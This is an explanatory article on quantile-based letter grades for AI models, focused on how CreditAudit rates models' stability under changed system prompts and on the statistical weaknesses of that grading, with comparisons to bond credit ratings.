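# Quantile-based letter grades for AI models, and the pitfalls of credit-style ratings

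## Why AI models are given letter grades

A letter grade for an AI model is an ordered label, such as A to F or AAA to BBB, that an evaluator gives the model in place of a measured number. That number may be the share of test questions the model answers correctly, the share of harmful requests it complies with, or how much its score changes when someone rewords its instructions. Some evaluators assign grades by ranking all the models they have measured and dividing the ranking into equal-sized groups. Others fix the boundaries between grades in advance. A few use words or stars instead of letters, but the same reasoning applies.

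### Small margins and non-specialist buyers

The scores of the top AI models have moved closer together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, tracks the Arena leaderboard, which uses people's votes between models' answers to rate the models on a scale modelled on chess ratings. In March 2026, the best models from four companies were within 22 points of each other: Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. In the previous year's edition, the top four spanned about 97 points. By the usual chess formula, a model with a 97-point lead wins about 64 of 100 comparisons, while one with a 22-point lead wins about 53. On tests of professional work such as tax and corporate finance, as little as 3 percentage points separated the top 15 models.

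Newer rankings look much the same. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra at about 62 points, Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol at 57. The order also changes with the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the general index of the research group Epoch AI. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167.

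Models with nearly equal scores can still differ greatly in other ways. GPT-6.2 Sol matches the older GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task. Stanford HAI expects cost, speed and reliability to matter more as scores converge. Evaluators who also measure these have several figures for each model, and many people who have to choose a model are not trained to interpret them.

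Schemes that grade AI models include RiskRubric, AILuminate, CreditAudit and the AI Energy Score. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body for computer security, says it created RiskRubric after hearing repeated complaints from security chiefs that approvals were piling up, engineers were waiting, and decisions about which model to trust with customers' data had become guesswork. RiskRubric gives each model a one-page "report card". MLCommons, the engineering consortium that runs the safety benchmark AILuminate, says one purpose of the benchmark is to inform purchasers. MLCommons founder Peter Mattson said at the launch that he wanted grades that "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with" (AIwire, *Shining a Light on AI Risks*). *CreditAudit* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes practitioners who are unsure which model to deploy, and offers its grades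 as "risk labels".

All of this testimony comes from organisations that offer grades, so it is weak evidence of how many buyers want them. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), also a supplier, has since reported that RiskRubric's grades proved useful in procurement. A better reason to expect demand is that letters make rules easy to write. A company can tell its staff to use nothing graded below B, and the staff can follow the rule without knowing what the evaluator measured. Large investors already treat bonds this way. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) explains that mutual funds, pension funds and insurers may use ratings to set thresholds for the credit risk they accept.

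### From a measurement to a grade

A continuous measure, such as a failure rate, can take any value within a range, including 3%, 3.2% or 3.21%. With fine enough measurement, two models will rarely tie. A letter grade has only a few possible values, so grading always loses some information.

Suppose an evaluator gives two models the same test five times, wording the instructions differently each time. The first model scores 71, 69, 71, 69 and 70. The second scores 76, 64, 76, 64 and 70. Both average 70, so a leaderboard that shows averages would rank them equally.

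The standard deviation is a number for how widely scores scatter around their average. To find it for the second model, take each score's distance from 70 (6, −6, 6, −6 and 0), square the distances (36, 36, 36, 36 and 0) and add them up, which gives 144. Divide by one less than the number of scores, here 4, to get 36, and take the square root. The standard deviation is 6 points. For the first model the same steps give 1 point. (Statisticians divide by 4 and not 5 because scores always lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one, and the smaller divisor corrects for that.)

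Whether the difference between 1 and 6 matters depends on the buyer. If an application stops working whenever accuracy drops below 65, it will stop working under two of the five wordings with the second model and under none with the first. An average score describes what to expect overall, while a risk measure describes how often, or how badly, results may fall short of what the buyer needs. The standard deviation is a rough risk measure because it counts a better-than-average 76 as heavily as a worse-than-average 64.

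To turn such numbers into grades, an evaluator needs boundaries, and one way to place them is with quantiles. A quantile is a value that splits a list at a chosen share. The best-known is the median, with half the list on either side; the three quartiles split the list into quarters. Take a pool, meaning a set of models measured together, of eight models with these standard deviations:

0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 3.0, 7.0

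The median is conventionally the midpoint between the fourth and fifth values, which is 1.05. The lower quartile is 0.75 and the upper quartile is 2.1. An evaluator who uses these three values as cut-offs gets four groups of two models each, and can grade them A, B, C and D from steadiest to least steady.

The letters form an ordinal scale, which shows the order of the models but not how far apart they are. In the pool of eight, the models at 1.0 and 1.1 are nearly identical but receive different letters, while those at 3.0 and 7.0 share a D. Arithmetic on the letters therefore has no firm meaning. We can't tell whether the step from A to B equals the step from C to D, or whether an A and a C average out to a B, without going back to the numbers.

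### The bond rating scale

The most familiar ordinal scale for risk comes from lending. A bond is a loan from investors to a company or government, which promises to pay interest and return the money on a set date. Rating agencies such as S&P Global Ratings, Moody's and Fitch Ratings publish opinions on whether the borrower will keep that promise. S&P describes its ratings as opinions about a borrower's ability and willingness to pay in full and on time. At S&P, a committee reviews an analyst's recommendation and votes on the rating. The borrower commonly pays the agency for the rating.

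S&P and Fitch write their top grade AAA, and Moody's writes it Aaa. The table below matches S&P's letters to Moody's as the brokerage Schwab does, and includes shortened versions of S&P's descriptions.

| S&P | Moody's | Capacity to meet financial commitments |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Aaa | Extremely strong |
| AA | Aa | Very strong |
| A | A | Strong, but somewhat susceptible to bad economic conditions |
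| BBB | Baa | Adequate, but more exposed to bad economic conditions |
| BB | Ba | Less vulnerable in the near term, with major uncertainties ahead |
| B | B | Sufficient at present, but more vulnerable to bad conditions |
| CCC, CC, C | Caa, Ca | Ranges from currently vulnerable to almost certain default |
| D | C | In default |

Plus and minus signs divide most of S&P's grades further. Grades of BBB− and above are "investment grade", and those of BB+ and below are "speculative grade". Investment grade originally referred to debt that bank regulators and market participants thought suitable for financial institutions to hold. It now refers more loosely to borrowers with relatively good credit quality. Fitch Ratings' *Rating Definitions* (2024) treats both terms as market conventions that imply no recommendation to buy. Because BBB is investment grade, it is a respectable grade for a bond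 even though it is fourth from the top.

An AA rating from S&P means only that S&P considers the bond less likely to default than a BBB bond. S&P does not offer its ratings as exact measures of the probability of default, which is the chance that a borrower fails to pay within a stated period. Fitch Ratings calls its ratings "ordinal measures of credit risk" and warns that borrowers with the same grade may differ slightly in risk. The agencies also differ in what they grade. Moody's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* counts both the risk of default and the money investors would expect to lose if it happens as part of credit risk.

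Past defaults suggest how unevenly credit ratings are spaced. Of companies that S&P Global Ratings rated BBB, 0.91% defaulted within three years, compared with 4.17% for BB, 12.41% for B, and 45.67% for CCC and CC together. The default rate rose with each lower rating, as it should, but the increase was about 3 percentage points from BBB to BB, 8 from BB to B, and 33 from B to CCC and CC.

### Grading on a curve and grading against a fixed standard

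Evaluators of AI models, like teachers, can grade on a curve or against a fixed standard. A teacher grading on a curve might give an A to the best fifth of the class, whatever they scored, while one using a fixed standard might give an A to everyone above 90%. The letters look the same under either method.

When every model in the pool improves, grades on a fixed scale can rise while grades on a relative scale stay the same. For example, five models might fail on 2%, 4%, 8%, 12% and 20% of a set of tasks, and new versions a year later might halve each of those rates. On the relative scale, the five models receive grades from A to E in order of rank in both years. On the fixed scale, an A requires a failure rate of 1% or less, a B 3% or less, a C 6% or less and a D 12% or less, and any higher rate receives an E.

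| Model | Failure rate, first year | Failure rate, second year | Relative grade, first → second year | Fixed grade, first → second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | A → A | B → A |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | B → B | C → B |
| 3 | 8% | 4% | C → C | D → C |
| 4 | 12% | 6% | D → D | D → C |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | E → E | E → D |

Every fixed grade rises by one letter, but no relative grade changes. The relative grades would also have stayed the same if all five failure rates had doubled instead. Someone who saw only the relative grades could not tell whether the models had improved greatly or got worse over the year.

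A model's relative grade can also change while its failure rate stays the same. If Model 3 had stayed at 8% while the other four models halved their rates, Model 4 would have overtaken it at 6% and received the C. Model 3 would have dropped to a D with the same failure rate that earned it a C the year before. Its grade on the fixed scale would have remained a D.

Fixed standards also have a weakness, because they can become less useful as the pool improves. If the five models halved their failure rates twice more, three would have an A and two a B, and the grades would no longer help much in choosing between them. The evaluator would then have to tighten the boundaries, and an A from before the change would no longer mean the same as an A after it. A relative scale avoids this problem because it spreads the pool over all the letters however good the models become.

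Which scale is more useful depends on what the buyer has to decide. A buyer who must pick one of the models on sale today mostly needs to know which is better, which a relative grade shows, but one who could also choose no model needs to know whether the best is good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's general index and would probably have earned the top grade on a curve.

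Evaluators already use fixed grade boundaries for both AI companies and AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) converts experts' ratings of AI developers into letters on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Because the boundaries are fixed, all of the developers could in principle earn an A, or none could.

Bond ratings are harder to classify, partly because the agencies call them relative. By this they mean that ratings rank borrowers by their vulnerability to default without assigning a specific probability of default to each letter, not that each letter has a quota. On its international scale, Fitch reserves AAA for "exceptionally strong capacity for payment of financial commitments" and does not require any particular share of borrowers to receive it, so a bad enough decade could leave the category almost empty. S&P calibrates its criteria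 against stress scenarios, with the aim of keeping ratings comparable across sectors and over time. Fitch's national scales, which compare borrowers within a single country, are closer to grading on a curve, and Fitch cautions that a given grade on them does not represent a fixed amount of default risk over time.

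## How CreditAudit assigns grades from AAA to BBB

CreditAudit grades models relative to one another, based on how steady their scores stay when the system prompt changes. The system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's input. Song, An and colleagues gave 13 models the same questions under ten versions of the system prompt and measured how far each model's score moved between versions. They then ranked the models from steadiest to least steady and divided the list into four groups: AAA, AA, A and BBB.

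### Three tests and ten templates

CreditAudit's questions come from three public multiple-choice tests, which a program can mark automatically. GPQA has graduate-level questions that a web search does little to solve. On its 198 hardest questions, experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts 34%, even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. *TruthfulQA* (2021) has 817 questions in 38 categories, written to draw out false statements that are common in the text models learn from. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) designed the third test, *MMLU-Pro*, partly to keep scores stable. It has 12,032 questions from 14 disciplines, most with ten answer options instead of the usual four. When they tried 24 styles of prompt, scores varied by about 2%, compared with 4 to 5% on the older test MMLU.

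CreditAudit uses a fixed random seed to sample questions from each test, and every model answers the same questions under every template. The sample size is almost certainly 100 per test. All 390 published scores (13 models, ten templates, three tests) are whole percentages, both odd and even, although the table prints two decimals. A sample of 50 would allow only even percentages, and the 198 hardest GPQA questions would produce fractions such as 47.47%. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares four of CreditAudit's six authors, reports using a fixed sample of 100 questions. At 100 per test, the whole audit comes to 39,000 answers.

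The ten templates imitate routine changes a developer might make. Their styles include instructions to output only the letter of the chosen option, to be brief, or to check the answer carefully. None is designed to trick the model into failing. Each template is worded separately for each test but keeps the same style. In raw data labels such as "Kimi-K2-Temp07", "Temp07" means template number 07, not temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is.

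If one template made the questions harder for every model, part of each model's fluctuation would come from the template. Song, An and colleagues therefore average the scores of all 13 models under each template, and they describe the result as nearly flat. Averages recalculated from their raw scores mostly fit that description. Nine of the ten are between 61.6 and 62.7, but template 07 averages 60.3, and 11 of the 13 models scored below their own mean under it. So a small part of the measured fluctuation is shared by most of the models.

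### Working out one fluctuation

Under template *t*, model *m* gets one overall score, the plain average of its three accuracies:

S(m,t) = [GPQA(m,t) + TruthfulQA(m,t) + MMLU-Pro(m,t)] / 3

With T templates, here ten, the mean score is

μ(m) = [S(m,1) + S(m,2) + … + S(m,T)] / T

and the fluctuation is the standard deviation of the same T scores:

σ(m) = √{ [(S(m,1) − μ(m))² + … + (S(m,T) − μ(m))²] / (T − 1) }

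Here is the calculation for Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The first four columns of scores are published, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Template | GPQA | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | Average | Distance from μ | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 47 | 83 | 54 | 61.33 | −2.63 | 6.93 |
| 01 | 51 | 83 | 61 | 65.00 | +1.03 | 1.07 |
| 02 | 49 | 79 | 65 | 64.33 | +0.37 | 0.13 |
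| 03 | 50 | 83 | 59 | 64.00 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| 04 | 52 | 86 | 63 | 67.00 | +3.03 | 9.20 |
| 05 | 52 | 83 | 59 | 64.67 | +0.70 | 0.49 |
| 06 | 48 | 85 | 60 | 64.33 | +0.37 | 0.13 |
| 07 | 48 | 84 | 59 | 63.67 | −0.30 | 0.09 |
| 08 | 47 | 85 | 58 | 63.33 | −0.63 | 0.40 |
| 09 | 45 | 84 | 57 | 62.00 | −1.97 | 3.87 |

The mean of the ten averages is 63.97, and the squared distances from it add up to 22.32 before rounding. Dividing by 9 gives 2.48, and the square root of that is 1.57, the published figure. Dividing by 10 would have given 1.49, so the published figures use T − 1. The same calculation for the other 12 models reproduces every published σ to two decimals. The divisor doesn't affect the grades, because dividing by T instead would shrink all 13 fluctuations by the same 5% without changing their order.

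Squaring gives the largest distances most of the weight. Templates 00 and 04 together account for 72% of Kimi-K2's total, because the model did unusually badly on one and unusually well on the other.

### The cut-offs and the results

A model receives AAA if its fluctuation is at or below the 25th percentile of the pool, AA if it is above the 25th but at or below the 50th, A if it is above the 50th but at or below the 75th, and BBB if it is above the 75th. The three cut-offs were 1.30, 1.57 and 2.04 points.

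| Model | Developer | Mean score (μ) | Fluctuation (σ) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | ByteDance | 70.77 | 0.63 | AAA |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 80.13 | 0.72 | AAA |
| Seed-1.6 | ByteDance | 81.87 | 1.24 | AAA |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 59.13 | 1.30 | AAA |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 62.30 | 1.43 | AA |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | 66.80 | 1.51 | AA |
| Kimi-K2 | Moonshot AI | 63.97 | 1.57 | AA |
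| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 58.53 | 1.79 | A |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 57.13 | 1.81 | A |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 52.20 | 2.04 | A |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 30.17 | 2.09 | BBB |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | 54.80 | 2.25 | BBB |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 67.27 | 2.63 | BBB |

Of the 13 models, four get AAA and three each get AA, A and BBB. AAA has the extra model because of how the rule treats values exactly on a cut-off. Thirteen ordered values have 12 gaps between them, so by the usual convention the 25th percentile is three gaps above the lowest value, exactly on the fourth model. The 50th percentile falls on the seventh and the 75th on the tenth. The three cut-offs are therefore the fluctuations of Qwen3-32B, Kimi-K2 and Llama 3.3 70B. These models get the better grade only because the rule includes values at or below each cut-off. If it included only values below the cut-off, they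 would drop to AA, A and BBB.

In CreditAudit, BBB marks the least steady group in whatever pool of models was tested. Because BBB is a respectable grade for a bond, an investor could easily read it as milder criticism than the authors intend.

CreditAudit also publishes μ and σ for each test, and the fluctuation (σ) on a single test is often much larger than the overall fluctuation. Seed-1.6-Flash, the steadiest model overall at 0.63, has fluctuations of 1.91 on GPQA, 2.72 on TruthfulQA and 1.49 on MMLU-Pro. The overall figure is lower because averaging the tests first lets opposite movements cancel. Under template 00, the model had its best TruthfulQA score, 75, and its worst MMLU-Pro score, 74, so its overall average barely moved. At the other end of the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has a fluctuation of 11.07 on MMLU-Pro, by far the highest in the study. Its score fell to 51 and 45 under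 two templates but stayed between 71 and 77 under the other eight. Song, An and colleagues advise buyers to start with the overall grade and then check the test most like their own application.

### The authors' reasons for grading steadiness

Song, An and colleagues start from the fact that deployed systems keep changing. A developer adds a tool, changes the answer format or introduces a verification step, and each change alters the system prompt. If these changes strongly affect the model's behavior, the developer has to pay for more testing before each release, closer monitoring and more people to step in when something breaks. The researchers argue that these costs often matter more than a few points of average accuracy.

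GLM-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, have mean scores within half a point of each other, but their fluctuations are 1.51 and 2.63 and their grades are two steps apart. The practical difference is smaller than it looks from the grades, at least on the overall scores, where GLM-4.5's ten averages range from 64.33 to 69.33 and Flash-Lite's from 63.33 to 70.33. On MMLU-Pro alone, though, a developer who picked one of the two bad templates would have lost more than 20 points.

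The argument is strongest for agents, models that work through a task in many steps and call other software along the way. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, finishes 82% of such tasks. If a new system prompt lowers that rate to 97%, the model finishes only 54%. This is why Song, An and colleagues think a slightly weaker but steadier model can do better inside an agent than one with a higher average. But they ran no agent tasks, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model would call the wrong tool or break a required format halfway through a job.

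Independent evidence supports part of the claim. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of agent tasks, one for general assistance and one for customer service. They had another model write five paraphrases of each instruction, then divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original. This ratio differed substantially between models. Most models handled tool failures and changed data formats well, so their trouble with rewording is surprising. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved slightly while accuracy rose much more. Because Rabanser and colleagues reworded the task and not the system prompt, their results support measuring sensitivity to wording in general, but don't show that a model CreditAudit grades AAA would be a steadier agent than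 one it grades BBB.

### The map and the selection rule

Song, An and colleagues don't want buyers to use the grade alone. They plot each model by mean score and fluctuation, divide the plot at the median of each (62.3 and 1.57, respectively), and give a recommendation for each of the four regions. Based on the published values, the models fall into the regions as follows.

| | Mean score above 62.3 | Mean score below 62.3 |
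|---|---|---|
| **Fluctuation below 1.57** | "Safe default": Seed-1.6-Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Seed-1.6, GLM-4.5 | "Predictable baseline": Qwen3-32B |
| **Fluctuation above 1.57** | "Strong but scenario-fragile": Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | "Avoid by default": DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3 8B, GLM-4.5-Air |

Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 sit on the dividing lines because each is one of the medians. Of the remaining 11 models, nine are either strong and steady or weak and unsteady. Only Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are in the regions where a buyer has to trade strength against steadiness, so there are few cases that could show the map is useful.

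For agents and high-stakes uses, Song, An and colleagues recommend choosing a low-fluctuation grade first, then the model with the highest mean score within it. Among these 13 models, that is Seed-1.6, which also has the highest mean score overall. They give the mean score more weight when a developer controls the prompt tightly and the model answers only once, though they would still be wary of a model like Flash-Lite. They consider "predictable baseline" models a sensible choice on a small budget because steady behaviour is simpler to monitor.

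### Limits the authors admit

Song, An and colleagues limited all three tests to multiple-choice questions to keep the scoring transparent. They want later versions to cover open-ended writing, correct use of tools, adherence to required formats and success over many steps. Their grade also leaves out cost, speed, safety behaviour and patterns of refusal, which they say a buyer should weigh. They publish the spread of scores for each model because two models with the same σ can behave quite differently. One may vary slightly across all templates, while the other scores much worse under a single template.

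CreditAudit describes its ten templates as "a practical approximation" of the changes a real system goes through, but other set-ups can move a score much further. Llama 3 8B averages 24.8 on MMLU-Pro in CreditAudit. Wang and colleagues measured 41.0% for the same model in 2024, with prompts that included five worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The 16-point gap is hard to explain by the sample of 100 questions alone, and it is over three times the model's fluctuation across the ten templates on that test.

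A stable score can still be misleading. In a follow-up study, Song and colleagues looked for signs that models had seen the test questions, or close variants, during training. In the clean condition, one copy of a model passes the full question to a second copy, which answers it. In the noisy conditions, between one and nine copies each delete part of the question, reword it and add irrelevant material, and the answering copy works from what it receives. Damaged questions should not be easier, yet with eight noisy copies, ten of the 12 models beat their clean score. Song and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the fragments triggered memories of the test. With 100 questions, some of the gains could be luck, and several copies may together have restored what each had left out. Even so, their distinction between a stable score and a trustworthy one applies to CreditAudit, which tests only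 for stability.

The grades are also old for this field. The two Llama models date from 2024 and the other 11 from 2025. The newest, DeepSeek V3.2, came out in December 2025, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison has since described its successor, V4, as "almost on the frontier". The tests are dated too. Seed-1.6 had the best GPQA average in CreditAudit, 76.2. Artificial Analysis now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on the 198 hardest GPQA questions, and the testing company Vals AI has stopped running that test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026). A new audit would need harder questions, because a model's scores can't vary much if it gets nearly everything right under every template.

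## Choosing the number to be graded

Any fault in the number being graded carries over to the grade. CreditAudit grades models on σ, the standard deviation of a model's overall score across ten templates, but a low σ does not always mean that a model is steady. Song and colleagues published every score behind their grades, so anyone can check how much of each σ comes from the model's own sensitivity to prompts.

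### Swings that cancel out

Seed-1.6-Flash has the lowest σ in the pool, 0.63 points, partly because opposite swings on the three tests cancel out in its overall score. How much a model gains from this depends on whether its scores on the tests rise and fall together:

σ² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²)/9 + 2(c₁₂ + c₁₃ + c₂₃)/9

Here σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ are the fluctuations on the individual tests. The term c₁₂ is the covariance of the first two tests, which is positive if their scores tend to move in the same direction and negative if they tend to move in opposite ones. If scores on the three tests varied independently, the covariances would be zero and Seed-1.6-Flash would have a σ of 1.21, almost twice its published figure.

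The difference comes mostly from GPQA and TruthfulQA, whose scores have a correlation of −0.74 for this model. Under template 01, for example, the model tied its best GPQA score (67) and had its worst TruthfulQA score (66). The audit contains 39 such pairs, three for each model, and chance alone would produce at least one correlation this strong in about four of ten such audits, so there is little reason to expect the same pattern with ten new templates.

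Cancellation between tests also lowers σ at the other end of the table. If the tests were independent, σ would be 4.27 instead of 2.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 2.13 instead of 1.51 for GLM-4.5, whose grade would fall from AA to BBB. A buyer whose application resembles only one of the tests doesn't benefit from opposite swings on the other two, so the fluctuation on that test is the better guide.

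### A collapse on one test

Flash-Lite's high σ comes mostly from two low MMLU-Pro scores, 51 under template 04 and 45 under template 07. These are 23 and 29 points below its average under the other eight templates, but each lowers the overall score by only about 5 points. Without the two templates, Flash-Lite's σ would be 1.84 and its grade would be A, if the other models' figures stayed the same. Llama 3.3 70B would then drop to BBB without any change in its own scores.

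The model may have lost ability under those templates, or it may have answered in a form the marking program could not read. Song and colleagues use a fixed parsing rule to find the chosen option in the model's text, then compare it with the correct one. They prefer this to having a second model judge the answers because anyone can verify a fixed rule, but such a rule can still suit one style of answer better than another. If the program marked unreadable answers as wrong, about 31 unreadable answers out of 100 would explain the score of 51, and about 39 would explain the score of 45.

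The other scores suggest a formatting problem. Flash-Lite had its two best TruthfulQA results, 81 and 83, under the same two templates, and its best GPQA result, 62, under template 07. On average, the other 12 models lost less than a point on MMLU-Pro under either template. MMLU-Pro also has longer lists of options, so the program has more letters to recognise. The loss could still be real if the two templates discouraged the model from working through a problem before answering, but then its GPQA scores should have fallen too.

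*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied how small changes to a prompt affect scores and found a clear case of models failing because of formatting. When the researchers split words in the instructions for a programming test, models copied the broken spacing into their code. The code then failed almost every check, although its logic was often sound.

Someone would have to read Flash-Lite's 200 MMLU-Pro answers under the two templates and count the unreadable ones to distinguish formatting failures from lost ability. Both matter to a buyer, since an application can't use an answer it can't read. But a developer can often fix formatting with a clearer instruction or a better parser, and can do much less about lost ability. An evaluator should therefore publish the share of unreadable answers separately from accuracy.

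### Templates that are harder for everyone

Template 07 lowered most models' scores, so σ partly measures the template. Song and colleagues nevertheless consider average scores similar enough across templates to conclude that σ reflects the models.

The raw scores only partly support that conclusion. If the models had moved independently, the ten template averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.47 points, but it is actually 0.72. By an analysis of variance, the standard test for such differences, a spread this large would arise by chance roughly 1 time in 100. About 18% of the squared movement in the audit is common to the models.

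A simple correction is to subtract from each score the amount by which its template's average differs from the average of all templates:

corrected S(m,t) = S(m,t) − [average under template t − average under all templates]

Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 57.00 under template 07, where the average was 1.65 points below the overall average of 61.93. Adding back the 1.65 points gives a corrected score of 58.65. Making the same correction for every template lowers the model's σ from 1.30 to 1.00.

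The table below, calculated from the published scores, shows how this correction affects every model and what σ each model would have if its scores on the three tests had varied independently. The grades follow CreditAudit's rule of dividing the pool at its quartiles.

| Model | Published σ | σ with independent tests | σ with template averages subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 0.63 (AAA) | 1.21 (AAA) | 0.85 (AAA) |
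| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72 (AAA) | 1.10 (AAA) | 1.04 (AAA) |
| Seed-1.6 | 1.24 (AAA) | 1.06 (AAA) | 1.32 (AA) |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.30 (AAA) | 1.65 (AA) | 1.00 (AAA) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.43 (AA) | 1.27 (AAA) | 1.22 (AAA) |
| GLM-4.5 | 1.51 (AA) | 2.13 (BBB) | 1.55 (A) |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.57 (AA) | 1.43 (AA) | 1.76 (A) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.79 (A) | 1.94 (A) | 1.41 (AA) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.81 (A) | 1.75 (A) | 1.50 (AA) |
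| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.04 (A) | 1.77 (A) | 1.67 (A) |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.09 (BBB) | 2.39 (BBB) | 1.98 (BBB) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 2.25 (BBB) | 1.64 (AA) | 1.87 (BBB) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.63 (BBB) | 4.27 (BBB) | 2.30 (BBB) |

Subtracting the template averages changes six of the 13 grades. Only five models have the same grade in all three columns.

One weakness of the correction is that it assumes a hard template is equally hard for every model. Template 07 cost GLM-4.5-Air 4.8 points but left Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly above its usual score. Subtracting the average gives Gemini 1.65 extra points under that template, which adds variation that wasn't in its original scores. This is one reason Gemini's σ rises from 0.72 to 1.04.

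Song and colleagues instead recommend removing or rewriting a template that shifts every model's scores, then running the audit again. Simply leaving out template 07 changes three grades. GLM-4.5-Air rises from BBB to AA, while Kimi-K2 drops to A and Llama 3.3 70B to BBB.

### Variation without any change of template

A model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question under the same prompt. Its score would therefore vary somewhat between runs even if the template never changed. This variation is the noise floor, and a short calculation gives its size.

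Suppose a model has probability p of answering a given question correctly each time it sees it. The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its variance is p(1−p). This is zero for a question the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for a coin flip. CreditAudit's overall score is the average of 300 such results, 100 from each test. If the model answers each question independently, the variances add up, and dividing the sum by 300² gives the variance of the average. With v as the average of p(1−p) over the 300 questions, the noise floor is

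√(v/300)

If a fifth of the questions are coin flips for a model and it answers the rest the same way every time, v is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The noise floor is then 1.29 percentage points, just below the AAA cut-off of 1.30. With 10% coin flips it would be 0.91 points, and with 5%, 0.65. A model with no sensitivity to templates could therefore get AAA or any lower grade, depending on how many questions were coin flips for it.

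The variance in a model's scores is the sum of the variance from random noise and the variance from the templates. If the noise floor were 1.29 for Kimi-K2, whose σ is 1.57, the templates would account for a standard deviation of only about 0.9. With the same noise floor, the figure for Flash-Lite would still be 2.3. The noise floor also differs between models and tends to be low for a model that answers most questions correctly, which may partly explain why strong models in the audit also tend to be steady.

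Using the same questions throughout removes only part of the sampling noise from a comparison between prompt templates, although Song and colleagues argue that it separates the prompt's effect from that noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Fixing the questions removes the data noise but leaves the prediction noise. On the mathematics test MATH500, Wang found that the data noise in comparisons between models was typically less than half the prediction noise.

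Repeated runs of a single template would measure the noise floor directly. Calculating the variance of the answers to each question, averaging over the questions and dividing by their number gives a more precise estimate from the same runs than taking the variance of the total scores. In Wang's simulation, with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the total-score estimate was about 500 times that of the per-question estimate. For CreditAudit, four extra runs of one template would take 15,600 answers, compared with 39,000 for the original audit. They would show which models' scores varied more between templates than between identical runs.

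An evaluator can also set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word. The noise floor then falls close to zero, but σ may not improve much. If the model is almost evenly split on a question, a harmless change to the prompt's wording can still change its answer. Wang calls such fixes brittle because they only work on the exact same model. Asking more questions is more dependable, and four times as many would halve the noise floor.

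### Separating the prompt from the question

Romanou and colleagues measure sensitivity one question at a time. They took eight public tests, changed the wording or layout of the prompts without changing the right answers, and recorded whether each model answered each version of a question correctly. The changes included typing errors, extra spaces, stray quotation marks, added personas and paraphrases. They had a model judge 2,400 altered questions to check that the riskiest changes had left them answerable, and it found five failures.

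They then split the variance of the results in two:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions

The first part comes from the difficulty of the questions. If a model always gets the same half of them right and the other half wrong, all of its variance comes from difficulty. The second part comes from questions that a model gets right in some versions and wrong in others. The brittleness score is the second part as a share of the total variance.

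For most of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, brittleness accounted for roughly half of the variance. For the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, it accounted for more than a quarter. By comparison, a model that averages 62% and is right half the time on a fifth of the questions would have a brittleness of 21%, so the assumption behind the 1.29-point noise floor is not extreme. However, the changes in Brittlebench were often harsher than a reworded system prompt. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so their figures include prediction noise, and they describe the share they attribute to prompts as an upper bound.

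Brittleness can be high while σ is low. If a new template turns 20 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones, the score stays the same, but 40 users out of 300 get a different result. Brittlebench would count all 40 of these changes, while CreditAudit would measure no change in the score.

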